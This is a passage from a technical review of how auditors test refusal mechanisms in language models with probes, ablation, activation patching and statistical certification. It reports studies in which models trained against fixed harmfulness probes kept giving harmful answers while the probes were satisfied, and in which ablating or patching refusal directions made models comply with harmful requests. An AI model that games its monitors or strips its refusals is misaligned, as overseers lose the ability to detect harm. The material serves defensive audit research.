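One way to choose $k$ is by explained variance. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) subtracts a baseline model's activations from a fine-tuned model's and keeps the fewest components that explain 90% of the variation, up to 50. This measures how widely the activations have changed, but a component that explains little of the variation can still matter. In the study by Pan and colleagues described earlier, a minor component was necessary for refusing one style of jailbreak.

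Winninger's method ranks directions by eigenvalues, which measure how fast the classifier's output changes along each direction. One could also choose directions by keeping those with large eigenvalues, but Winninger found no clear relation between a direction's eigenvalue and how well it steered the model.

A third approach is to find a direction, erase it and then look for another. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, called this iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier, projected its direction out of the data and repeated this on what was left, aiming to stop when no linear classifier could beat guessing the most common label. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%.

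*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only one direction, the difference between the class means, and protected the same kind of information about as well as the 35 rounds had. The number of rounds is therefore not a reliable count of the directions that matter.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction exactly when all classes have the same mean. (This holds for losses that are convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy.) The method makes the means equal with the smallest possible change to the data:

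$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$ rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, $P$ projects onto the part correlated with the label, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. With two labels, such as refused and accepted, there is only one difference in means to remove. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE therefore removes at most one direction, no matter how many mechanisms the model has.

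In the two-signal model, activations are $(2,2)$ on harmful requests and $(0,0)$ on harmless ones. Erasing $a$ first leaves $b$ for another round, which gives a count of two directions. Projecting out $(1,1)$ moves the harmful activations to $(0,0)$ in one step, which gives a count of one. The earlier model with a single mechanism, which refuses when the sum of two coordinates exceeds 3, has the same activations. An auditor therefore cannot determine from these activations alone whether the model has a backup.

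Information about harmfulness may remain even after refitting stops finding new directions. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that an attribute can seem absent from a whole dataset but still be recoverable within a subgroup. Suppose fraud requests score 1 on some direction, violent requests score −1, and harmless requests average 0. If there are equal numbers of fraud and violent requests, harmful and harmless requests have the same mean score, although either harmful category alone is easy to separate from the harmless requests.

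*Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still be useful for ranking after the means are equal. If three harmful prompts score 1, 1 and −2 and every harmless prompt scores 0, both means are 0, but the AUROC is 2/3.

Any search also covers only certain layers, tokens, prompts and types of classifier, so failing to find a signal doesn't show that none exists. Similarly, cone optimisation can't rule out undiscovered regions that control refusal.

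### What sixteen probes cost

Reading sixteen directions takes hardly more computation than reading one. Finding them can take a lot of computation, though Winninger estimates that RFM takes seconds on a laptop, compared with hours for cone optimisation. False alarms and the need for test data are bigger problems.

If each of sixteen probes flags 1% of harmless prompts, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given harmless prompt is

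$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.149$$

or about 15%. Probes that tend to make the same errors would give a lower rate, down to 1% if they all flag the same prompts. The same arithmetic applies when an auditor tests sixteen categories and each test has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a failure.

Bringing the overall rate back to 1% requires each probe to flag only about 0.06% of harmless prompts. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, this raises each threshold from 2.33 to 3.23. A probe then misses 22% of the requests in its own category instead of 5%.

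Using several probes helps more when the categories' directions differ more. A single probe with a 1% false-alarm rate misses 63% of requests in a category whose direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the probe's, so a battery of probes does much better there. At a cosine of 0.87, which is typical of refusal directions for different kinds of harm, the single probe misses only 12%, so fifteen more probes would add little.

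An auditor also needs enough harmless prompts to set such strict thresholds. A rate of 0.06% is about one prompt in 1,600, so estimating it takes several thousand prompts. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) set a threshold for 1% false alarms with only 40 to 47 harmless examples at a time. This put the threshold just above the highest score among those examples, and the paper describes its detection rates as only indicative.

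A battery of probes should also be compared with the model's own replies at the same false-alarm rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) made this comparison by letting each monitor flag as many benign prompts as the model itself refused. The monitors did no better than the model's refusals.

Small training sets cause a different problem. With 64 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, finding a weight vector that gives each prompt a chosen score means solving 64 linear equations with 4,096 unknowns. Unless some activations are linear combinations of others, a solution exists for every labelling, including random ones. Cover's theorem, which *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) discusses, extends this to larger samples. For $N$ points in general position in $n$ dimensions, a linear classifier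 without an offset can produce the following share of all labellings:

$$2^{1-N}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

The share is 1 as long as $N \le n$, and it falls to one half at $N = 2n$. Winninger's 1,000 training prompts (500 pairs) are therefore few enough to memorise in a model with 4,096 coordinates. In practice, *RAPTOR* (2026) found that a linear classifier could fit its few-shot training data without error in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer.

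Projecting the activations onto 16 dimensions first reduces the share for 64 prompts to about 2 in 100,000. But this helps only if the auditor chose those dimensions without using those prompts' labels. Otherwise, the memorisation may already have happened when the auditor chose them.

The auditor therefore has to test on prompts that weren't used to choose the directions, layers or thresholds. The shuffled-label control has to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of directions. A probe trained on shuffled labels may still fit the training set perfectly, but its AUROC on new prompts should be near 0.5. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applies this idea to probes for properties of words and reports *selectivity*, the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones.

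Random directions are a weaker control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that their AUROCs were close to 0.5 at every layer of six models. The average has to be near 0.5, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4. Only the narrow spread shows that an arbitrary direction wouldn't separate the prompts.

Even held-out scores are noisy. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless test prompts, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The best of sixteen independent useless probes would reach an AUROC of 0.63 on average. An auditor who reports the best probe or layer therefore needs to confirm its score on another set of prompts.

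### Training a model against its probes

In the cases discussed so far, nothing pushed the model to satisfy the probes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study, researchers started with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal direction had been removed. They then trained both models to produce text that harmfulness probes would classify as safe.

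They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 benign replies, using activations from layer 19. These probes read the tokens of the reply, unlike most of the probes described earlier, which read the prompt. The main comparison was between a single linear probe and a *polytope* of 16 non-linear probes. Each of the 16 computes

$$z_k(h) = w_k^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh + e) + b_k$$

where $E$ and $e$ define features that all 16 share, and the detector flags a token if any $z_k$ is positive. The polytope is thus a battery with the same rule as the monitor above.

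At each training step, the model wrote replies to harmful and benign prompts, and the loss penalised every token that the probes didn't place safely on the benign side:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\, 1 + z_k(h_t)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of reply tokens, and $K$ is the number of probes. A second term kept the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to the original ones. The researchers kept the probes fixed in some runs and refitted them after every step in others, either by continuing from the old weights ("updated") or by starting again ("retrained").

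The table shows the average harmfulness, from 0 to 1, of replies to 40 harmful requests, and the AUROC of a linear probe trained after fine-tuning. For each run, the researchers selected the least harmful version that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability.

| Probes used in training | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: AUROC | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
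| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe, fixed | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe, retrained | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 16-part polytope, fixed | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 16-part polytope, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 16-part polytope, retrained | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

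Fixed probes failed in both designs. The probe loss dropped to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Activations for harmful and benign replies had shifted together until both lay on the benign side of the old boundary. Sixteen non-linear probes gave no better protection against this than one linear probe.

Harmful answers became much rarer with refitted probes. In Mistral, the number of probes again made little difference. Results for polytopes of 1 to 64 parts largely overlapped, and the single linear probe did about as well. In Llama, the polytope did better than the single probe when the researchers updated the probes (0.05 compared with 0.22) but worse when they retrained them (0.22 compared with 0.10). These results are too inconsistent to show that more probes help.

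The type of probe may matter more than the number. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade ordinary linear probes but not probes that combined information across tokens.

For an audit, the AUROC columns are the most informative. They hardly change, although harmfulness ranges from 0.01 to 0.76. The Llama model trained against a fixed linear probe and the one trained against an updated linear probe both have an AUROC of 0.90, but their harmfulness scores are 0.53 and 0.22. Even the starting model, which had lost its refusal direction, has an AUROC of 0.89. (These figures are the best across all layers, so they are slightly optimistic. On three other datasets, the AUROCs after training against updated probes ranged from 0.91 to 1.00.)

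The study presents the stable AUROC as good news because harmful text remains detectable after training. That is useful for monitoring, but someone auditing refusal learns only that the models still distinguish harmful from harmless text.

The safer models didn't learn to refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their replies to harmful prompts. They more often changed the subject, pretended to comply or produced broken text. For example, one model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.

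Their safety was also fragile, which the AUROC didn't indicate. Fine-tuning the updated-polytope version of Llama on 400 harmless conversations raised its harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the harmfulness of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had ordinary refusal training, only from 0.11 to 0.12.

The fixed-probe runs show that a model that still gives harmful answers can pass a re-audit that uses an old reply-reading probe at its old threshold. A large angle between an old and a new probe doesn't prove damage, since the refitted linear probes in this study rotated by up to about 90° while the separation remained.

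Refusal directions also drift during ordinary fine-tuning, when nobody is optimising against a probe. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't specifically push the model to satisfy all sixteen probes at once, so a fixed set of probes may be more likely to detect a change then than after training against those probes. If the developer used probes in training, the auditor should at least use different ones.

### What the extra directions add

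The table below gives the results of applying the designs to the two-signal model, with the intact version as the reference. The last column compares the differences in means.

| Version | One linear score, $a + b$ | Separate probes on $a$ and $b$ | Angle to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | AUROC 1 | both AUROC 1 | 0° |
| Disconnected | AUROC 1 | both AUROC 1 | 0° |
| $b$ lost | AUROC 1 | probe on $b$ fails | 45° |
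| $a$ lost | AUROC 1 | probe on $a$ fails | 45° |

Separate probes and the subspace comparison each detect the loss of either signal, which a single combined score doesn't. But the auditor has to know about $b$ beforehand, and losing $b$ matters only if the model used it.

No design detects the disconnected version, because the break comes after the layer that the probes read. Probing more directions still only measures how activations correlate with labels, which doesn't show what later layers do with those activations.

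Labunets found a similar gap between geometry and function in the published training stages of OLMo 2 1B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model already refused nearly all of the 60 harmful test prompts. Its refusal direction was closely aligned with the final model's, and the two had similar lengths and stable ranks. Yet ablating the direction removed far less refusal after supervised fine-tuning than in the later versions.

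## What can interventions show that probes cannot?

Labunets could see this difference between the versions of OLMo 2 only by ablating the direction. Ablation is one of several ways to intervene on a model, and they are used to test different things.

### Detecting, steering and silencing

*A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a forum post from April 2026, separates three uses of a direction. A direction *detects* refusal if activations on refused requests score higher along it. It *steers* refusal if pushing activations along it changes how often the model refuses, so steering tests sufficiency. It *silences* refusal if projecting it out of the activations makes refusals rarer, so silencing tests necessity. The post argues that researchers usually test only the first two.

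The author tested directions for refusal and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Some were differences in means, and others came from logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. According to the post, every direction reached an AUROC of at least 0.91 on held-out data and could steer the model, with larger pushes having larger effects. Silencing the directions had mixed results.

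| Model and behaviour | Does the difference in means silence it? | Does the trained probe's direction silence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | yes | yes |
| Gemma 2, refusal | no (moved 3 points the wrong way) | yes |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | yes | no |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | no (AUROC 0.49) | no, at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

Neither method of finding a direction is reliably better. The trained probe succeeds on Gemma, where the difference in means fails, and the reverse happens for sycophancy in Llama.

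The Mistral row contradicts the text, since a direction with an AUROC of 0.49 performs no better than chance. Its failure to suppress refusal therefore doesn't show that a good detector can lack a causal role. The post mentions four model families, but the table covers only three. Gemma is the clearest case for refusal.

### Why a good detector can fail to silence

The post's explanation is that a difference in means can mix the direction the model uses with other differences between the two sets of prompts, such as formality or length. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a refusal signal $c$ and a measure of formality $f$, and the model refuses when $c > 1$. Harmful requests average $(2, 0)$ and harmless ones average $(0, -6)$. Within each group, $c$ and $f$ vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 3 respectively.

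The difference in means is $(2, 6)$, so it is mostly formality. It still detects harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.94. It can also steer the model toward refusal, because adding it to the average harmless activation gives $(2, 0)$, which the model refuses. But ablating it turns $c$ into $0.9c - 0.3f$, which averages 1.8 for both harmful and harmless requests. With normally distributed coordinates, the refusal rate on harmful requests falls only from 98% to 79%, while the rate on harmless ones rises from 2% to 79%. Ablating $c$ itself would stop every refusal.

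A trained probe can do better here because it takes the noise into account. If both groups have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear direction for separating them is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

In the example this is proportional to $(8, 0.67)$, which is almost entirely the refusal signal. For the difference in means to be optimal, the two groups must have identical covariance, and the noise generally must also be equally large in every direction. The post states only the first condition.

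The protocol uses a simplified form of this correction. It removes the direction along which activations vary most within each group, then computes a "whitened" difference in means from what is left. In the example, this removes formality and leaves $(2, 0)$. The cosine between the original and whitened directions measures how much the correction changed the direction. If the cosine is at least 0.80, the protocol uses the original direction, and otherwise the whitened one. It then ablates the chosen direction and accepts it only if a 95% confidence interval for the change in the behaviour excludes zero.

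For Gemma, the cosine was 0.54, and whitening turned the 3-point rise into a 17-point fall. The post gives no margin of error for either figure. For refusal in Llama, the cosine was at least 0.92, and whitening made the direction slightly less effective. This can happen when the signal the model uses is itself a large source of variation, because whitening then removes part of it.

The protocol found a working direction in 17 of 22 test cases and raised an alarm in the other five. But the author chose the cosine threshold of 0.80 after seeing these cases. No cosine fell between 0.55 and 0.92, so any threshold in that gap would have given the same results, and the data can't show that 0.80 is right for another model. The author calls its transfer to other features the least certain claim in the post.

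The alarm also overstates the result. It is taken to mean that no linear direction at that layer turns off the behaviour, but the protocol has tried only one. In Gemma, the plain difference in means failed, and it would have been wrong to conclude from this that no direction works.

There is a further complication that whitening doesn't address. Directional ablation sets the component along a direction to zero, which may be an unusual value even for harmless requests. In the example, one could instead move that component to its harmless average:

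$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top(x - \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

With the same impure direction, this would cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%. An intervention can therefore fail to suppress refusals because of its zero point as well as its direction.

These findings all come from one person's forum post, though the author has published code for the experiments. The author also saw the same mismatch appear during fine-tuning, and quotes a related remark from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the causal effects of individual features often changed over post-training. An auditor who has shown that intervening on a direction suppresses refusal would therefore have to repeat the test after an update.

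### A feature that accompanies refusals

Conversely, a direction can be active in nearly every refusal without having the effect that its activity suggests. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters that either decline factual questions or answer them wrongly. These refusals express a lack of knowledge and are unrelated to harm.

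In Qwen3 1.7B, Kazei found a sparse-autoencoder feature associated with apologies that was active on 97% of refusals. Adding its direction to the activations in 60 runs never made the model open with "Sorry" or "Oops", but it did produce eight refusals, all beginning with "There". Nobody could have predicted these results from how often the feature was active. The experiment tests only sufficiency, so it doesn't show whether ordinary refusals need the feature.

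Another feature was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of wrong answers. Pushing it made the model begin all 30 tested replies with a typical refusal opening such as "As of". So two features that were both active on nearly every refusal had very different effects.

Even so, only about 30% of those replies ended up as refusals, and the rest went on to answer. When Kazei left the activations alone and forced the first word to be "As", 37% of replies were refusals. An auditor who scored the activation intervention by the first token would report complete success, although it produced no more refusals than forcing one word did.

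A probe's accuracy was also a poor guide to its steering power. Kazei trained one probe on activations before the model's final normalisation step and another on activations after it. The probes distinguished refusals from wrong answers almost equally well (88.9% and 89.4%), but at the same dose, steering with the first changed 41% of opening words and steering with the second changed 92%.

### Replacing whole activations

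Adding or ablating a direction makes the same kind of edit on every prompt. *Activation patching* instead copies a whole activation from one run of the model into another. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used patching to test whether refusal works like a switch that is equally easy to turn off and on.

They gave models questions with two possible answers, A and B. One version of the prompt asked for the answer. The other told the model to withhold it for safety reasons and write only "REFUSE". The two versions had the same number of tokens, so every activation in the answering run had a counterpart in the refusing run. If $h^A$ and $h^R$ are the activations of the two runs at the same layer and position, the researchers could replace one with the other or add a multiple of the average difference across $n$ pairs:

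$$h^R \leftarrow h^A \qquad\text{or}\qquad h^A \leftarrow h^A + \lambda\bar{s}, \quad \bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i^R - h_i^A\big)$$

A patch carries over everything that differs between the two runs at that point, including the question-specific details that the average difference leaves out.

In Qwen2.5 7B, a probe recovered the withheld answer perfectly from the refusing run. When the team replaced only the last token's activation in that run with the one from the answering run, at either layer 22 or layer 26, the model always gave the correct answer, although half of the replies still contained refusal wording. The reverse patch, which copied activations from the refusing run into the answering run, was much less effective, as the table shows for layer 16.

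| Positions replaced | Replies that answer | Replies that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 50% | 0% |
| Last two | 17% | 66% |
| Last three | 0% | 84% |
| Last four | 100% | 0% |

Replacing one position stopped half of the answers but produced no refusals. Replacing two or three made the model refuse most of the time, but replacing a fourth undid the effect completely. Liu and colleagues treat that reversal as interference between positions and don't explain it further.

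Their main measure of the asymmetry is less convincing than these replies. It compares only the model's scores for "A" and "B". After the reverse patch, the correct letter still scores higher half the time, the same rate as in the unpatched refusing run, so on this measure the reverse patch matched its target.

The team's controls suggest that the asymmetry isn't only due to refusals being longer than one-letter answers. Length could matter because, after the first token, the model attends to earlier positions, which still hold activations from the answering run. But in one control, the model was instructed to write a full sentence that began with the wrong letter, and a patch restored that exact sentence every time. In another, the model had to give just the wrong letter, and patches at one position worked in both directions.

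The pattern also appeared in other models, with exceptions. A patch at the last position led five of the seven models tested to answer, while the reverse patch produced refusals at most 17% of the time. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, neither patch changed the replies.

The main experiments tested refusals that a prompt told the model to give, which may work differently from refusals learned in safety training. The team also patched Qwen2.5 7B on 66 harmful requests, selected from 108 because the model gave stable replies to them. The patches made the model produce harmful content in 59% to 64% of cases, depending on the layer. The reverse patches restored refusal in 45% of cases at layer 16 but in almost none at layers 22 and 26.

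In Qwen2.5 7B, the direction of the average difference between the two runs accounted for 84% to 89% of the squared difference between them. Adding half the average difference at layer 16 stopped all the answers, but refusals reached 84% only when the researchers added twice the average difference. At moderate strengths, many replies were neither proper answers nor proper refusals, so an audit that counts every failure to answer as a refusal would overstate how well this direction produces refusals.

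In both Gemma 4 models, removing the average difference ended refusals and restored answers, but adding it didn't produce refusals. In the larger Qwen models, neither removing nor adding it had any effect, even though it accounted for 72% to 91% of the total.

The null result for the 32-billion-parameter model should be interpreted cautiously, because the team reports the direction's geometry at layers 16, 22 and 26, where patching whole activations also had no effect. Patches changed the model's preference between the two letters only from layer 40 onwards. Little can be inferred about a direction from its failure at a point where replacing the entire activation also does nothing. An auditor should therefore first find a point where a full patch works, and test directions there.

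### When ablation changes nothing

If ablating a direction leaves refusal intact, the model may not use that direction, or it may have a backup that takes over. Prakash and colleagues found features that behave like such backups. In the two-signal model, which refuses when either $a$ or $b$ exceeds 1, ablating $a$ has no more effect than ablating an unused direction.

*Joint ablation* can separate these cases by removing both candidates in the same run. For two signals, the useful outcomes are as follows.

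| Ablate only $a$ | Ablate only $b$ | Ablate both | What follows for the tested prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops refusing | still refuses | stops refusing | refusal depends on $a$, and $b$ can't replace it |
| stops refusing | stops refusing | stops refusing | refusal needs both, so neither is a backup |
| still refuses | still refuses | stops refusing | refusal survives the loss of either one, but not both |
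| still refuses | still refuses | still refuses | undecided |

The last row could mean that neither direction matters, that a third mechanism remains, or that the ablation missed the relevant signal. It doesn't support redundancy, because a model that uses neither direction would give the same result.

In practice refusal rates fall by degrees. If $D_S$ is the drop in the refusal rate after ablating a set of directions $S$, then

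$$I = D_{\{a,b\}} - D_{\{a\}} - D_{\{b\}}$$

measures how much more the joint ablation does than the two single ones together. If each single ablation lowers refusal by 5 points and the joint one lowers it by 80, then $I$ is 70 points. A large positive value is what backups would produce.

This result doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate, though. Suppose a model refuses when $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 > 3$, and each coordinate equals 2 on harmful requests. The model still refuses after losing any one coordinate, because the sum is 4, but stops after losing two, because the sum is 2. This is one mechanism with more signal than it needs. To distinguish it from true backups, the auditor can ablate all the candidates except one. In the two-signal model, the remaining signal at its natural strength is enough to cause a refusal. In the summing model, the remaining coordinate is only 2, so the model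 doesn't refuse.

In a related example, Liu and colleagues patched activations at layer 16 of Qwen2.5 7B. Patching a single attention head, the whole attention output or the whole MLP output had no effect in either direction. Replacing the full activations at the same three positions made the model answer every time in one direction and refuse 84% of the time in the other. This doesn't show that the model has backup components, because the full activation also contains everything that earlier layers have added. But it does show that several small interventions can each have no effect at a place where a larger one has a large effect.

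Redundancy at one layer can also hide a shared weakness earlier in the network. If $a$ and $b$ are both computed from the same signal $h$, ablating either one alone leaves refusal intact, but fine-tuning that removes $h$ disables both. An auditor who has found two working signals can therefore claim only that refusal survives the ablations they tested.

*Sequential ablation* handles a backup that stays silent in normal operation. Suppose $h$ is 2 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, and the model computes

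$$a = h, \qquad b = h - a$$

and refuses if $a > 1$ or $b > 1$. On every ordinary prompt, $b$ is 0. No probe can learn from it, and a difference in means has no component along it. Once the auditor ablates $a$, however, $b$ rises to 2 on harmful requests and keeps the refusal going. The auditor can now run the altered model on harmful and harmless prompts again, find $b$ from the new activations, and ablate both.

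Sequential ablation has to rerun the model in each round. Iterative nullspace projection instead repeatedly removes directions from stored activations, which can't react to the removal, so $b$ would stay at 0 in every round.

The order matters too. An auditor who somehow started with $b$ would see no effect and might discard it as unused, when it is in fact the backup. It is therefore worth testing discarded directions again after removing the ones that matter. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since sixteen directions have 65,535 non-empty combinations. A sequential search tries far fewer, but it can miss a backup that becomes active only after some combination it never tries. (How many prompts each test needs is a separate question.)

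All these tests need a control for general damage, usually ablating an equal number of random directions. This control is lenient because ablating a random direction removes little of the activation. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically carries only $1/\sqrt{d}$ of an activation's length, or 1.6% for 4,096 dimensions, while a refusal direction may carry far more. A fairer control would ablate unrelated directions that carry about as much of the length as the refusal directions do. If that also stops refusal, the auditor can't attribute the effect to the refusal directions.

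### Activations the model never produces

A common objection to interventions is that they put the model into states it never reaches by itself, so its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally works. The most obvious concern is the size of the edit. In Qwen3 1.7B, Kazei pushed activations away from the refusal direction by about 0.3 times their usual length to stop refusals. Between 6 and 12 of 30 refusals survived, depending on how Kazei had found the direction, compared with 29 or 30 after pushes of the same size in random directions. But at 1.2 times the usual length, a push in one random direction turned 16 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers.

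In Llama 3.2 3B, pushes of about eight times the usual length in one direction turned 83% of a small set of wrong answers into refusals, and pushes in the opposite direction turned 75%. An effect that doesn't depend on the sign of the push can't be specific to refusal. An auditor should therefore test both signs, test random pushes of equal size, and report the size of the edit relative to the activations.

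Small edits to an activation can also mislead. Suppose the activation has three coordinates, $(u, v, w)$. The model refuses when $v + w > 1$, and $u$ has no effect on later layers. Harmful requests give $(4, 0, 2)$ and harmless ones give $(0, 0, 0)$. In ordinary use, $v$ is always 0, so refusal depends only on $w$.

The direction $\hat{d} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ doesn't involve $w$. Ablating it on a harmful request gives $(2, -2, 2)$, so $v + w$ is 0 and the model answers. Copying the harmful request's component along $\hat{d}$ into a harmless request gives $(2, 2, 0)$, and the model refuses. Ablation also leaves harmless requests unchanged. So $\hat{d}$ passes every test of a refusal direction, although the model's ordinary refusals don't use it.

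This kind of result is an illusion produced by *subspace patching*, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. The patched direction combines a coordinate that varies but has no effect ($u$) with one that has an effect but normally doesn't vary ($v$). The difference in $u$ sets the size of the edit, which also changes $v$. A difference in means avoids this problem because it has no component along a coordinate whose average is the same in both groups. A direction found by optimisation can still have it, since the training rewards any vector that produces the desired replies.

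Ablating both $u$ and $v$ exposes the illusion, because the activation becomes $(0, 0, 2)$ and the model refuses again. If refusal depended on $\hat{d}$, this ablation should stop it too, since the plane of $u$ and $v$ contains $\hat{d}$. An auditor who doesn't know the coordinates can split a direction into a part along which ordinary activations vary and a part along which they hardly vary, then test whether the effect depends on writing unusual values into the second part.

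Rejecting every direction with a normally inactive part would be a mistake, though, because it would exclude the backups that the auditor is looking for. A silent backup looks exactly like $v$ on ordinary prompts, because it can affect the reply but never varies. Any test for backups also has to disable the main mechanism, which puts the model in an unusual state. A backup differs from the illusion in where the unusual value comes from. In the sequential ablation example, the model's own later layers raise $b$ after the auditor removes $a$, whereas in the illusion the edit itself writes the value into $v$.

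Patching whole activations reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The model really produced each copied activation, but the surrounding activations come from a different run, and the combination may never occur naturally. When Liu and colleagues replaced a fourth position, the model suddenly started answering again, which suggests that such combinations can greatly affect its output.

How much the objection matters also depends on the claim. An unnatural edit that makes a model comply with harmful requests may reveal little about how refusal normally works in the model, but it does show that anyone who can edit the activations or build the same change into the weights can bypass the refusals.

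## How much can a finite number of tests certify?

Suppose an auditor ablates a direction and the model then complies with 20 harmful requests in a row. The ablation might still fail on one request in ten, because an ablation with that failure rate would succeed on all 20 requests 12% of the time. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He et al.) derives how many tests a claim about a mechanism needs and applies the result to the refusal directions of several chat models.

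### When data can settle a claim

The framework describes a system by its *mechanism* $\theta$, which determines how likely each outcome is under each intervention. A *claim* states that some quantity $F(\theta)$ exceeds a threshold $c$. For refusal, $F$ could be the probability that the model answers a randomly chosen harmful request while a certain direction is ablated, and $c$ could be 0.9. The claim is false for every mechanism with $F(\theta) \le c$.

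The auditor can choose among several *actions*, each of which combines an intervention with something to record. Under mechanism $\theta$, action $a$ gives an outcome with distribution $P^a_\theta$. A certificate may assert the claim after any trial, and its level $\alpha$ limits the probability that it ever asserts a false claim, however long the audit runs. (An ordinary significance test has no such guarantee if the auditor checks the result after every trial and stops at the first good one.)

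At $\alpha = 0.05$, the data have to favour the true mechanism over every falsifying one by roughly 20 to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between two outcome distributions measures how much evidence one trial adds on average. The *information distance* is this amount for the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to rule out:

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta' \in \overline{\mathcal{H}_c}}\ \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

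Here $\overline{\mathcal{H}_c}$ is the set of falsifying mechanisms together with its boundary, and $w_a$ is the share of trials that the auditor uses for action $a$. The infimum corresponds to the hardest case for a given split of the trials, and the maximum to the best split.

If $D^*$ is positive, any certificate that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs, on average, at least this many trials:

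$$\mathbb{E}[N] \ge \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*(\theta)}$$

He and colleagues also give a procedure whose number of tests approaches this bound as $\alpha$ gets smaller, even if the auditor knows nothing about the mechanism beforehand.

If $D^*$ is zero, the probability of certifying the claim is at most $\alpha$ for any certificate and any amount of data, even when the claim is true. $D^*$ is zero for an auditor who sends only ordinary prompts to the two-signal model, because the model gives the same replies with and without its backup. The paper's example is a pair of small networks, one with feedback connections and one without, whose outputs have identical probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. No number of input–output trials at that delay can distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

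### The minimum cost of a refusal claim

When each trial tests one direction and has a yes-or-no outcome, the information distance has a simple form. If the true success rate is $p$ and the threshold is $\tau$, with $p > \tau$, the hardest falsifying mechanism to rule out has a success rate of exactly $\tau$, so

$$D^* = p\log\frac{p}{\tau} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\tau}$$

Suppose ablation prevents refusal 98.6% of the time and the auditor wants to certify a rate above 90%. Then

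$$D^* = 0.986\log\frac{0.986}{0.9} + 0.014\log\frac{0.014}{0.1} \approx 0.0900 - 0.0275 = 0.0625$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the numerator is $\log 20 \approx 3.00$, so the auditor needs at least 48 trials on average. Even if the ablation always worked, the auditor would need at least 28.

The number of trials needed rises steeply as the true rate approaches the threshold. It is about 180 at a true rate of 95% and about 5,200 at 91%, because $D^*$ shrinks with the square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold when that gap is small. In separate audits, which tested attention heads, three claims with a threshold of 98% remained uncertified after 200,000 queries each. The best candidates succeeded 98.04% to 98.10% of the time, so the claims were probably true, but the margins were too small to certify within the budget.

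### The audit of refusal directions

The candidate directions were differences in means, computed from 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions at every layer except the last and at each of the last five prompt tokens. This gave 115 to 195 candidates per model. He and colleagues tried each one on 24 instructions, tested the best twelve on 100 more and registered the best six before the audit began. For each live query, they then drew a random request, intervened with one of the six directions and recorded whether the model refused.

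The requests came from fixed sets of 572 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the five models that refused most of the harmful requests. It gives the number of queries needed to certify a success rate above 90%, and the minimum is the bound for the ablation claim.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after ablation | Minimum average trials | Ablation queries used | Harmless requests refused, before and after addition | Addition queries used |
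|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 64.7% → 1.4% | 48 | 200 | 7.5% → 94.5% | 886 |
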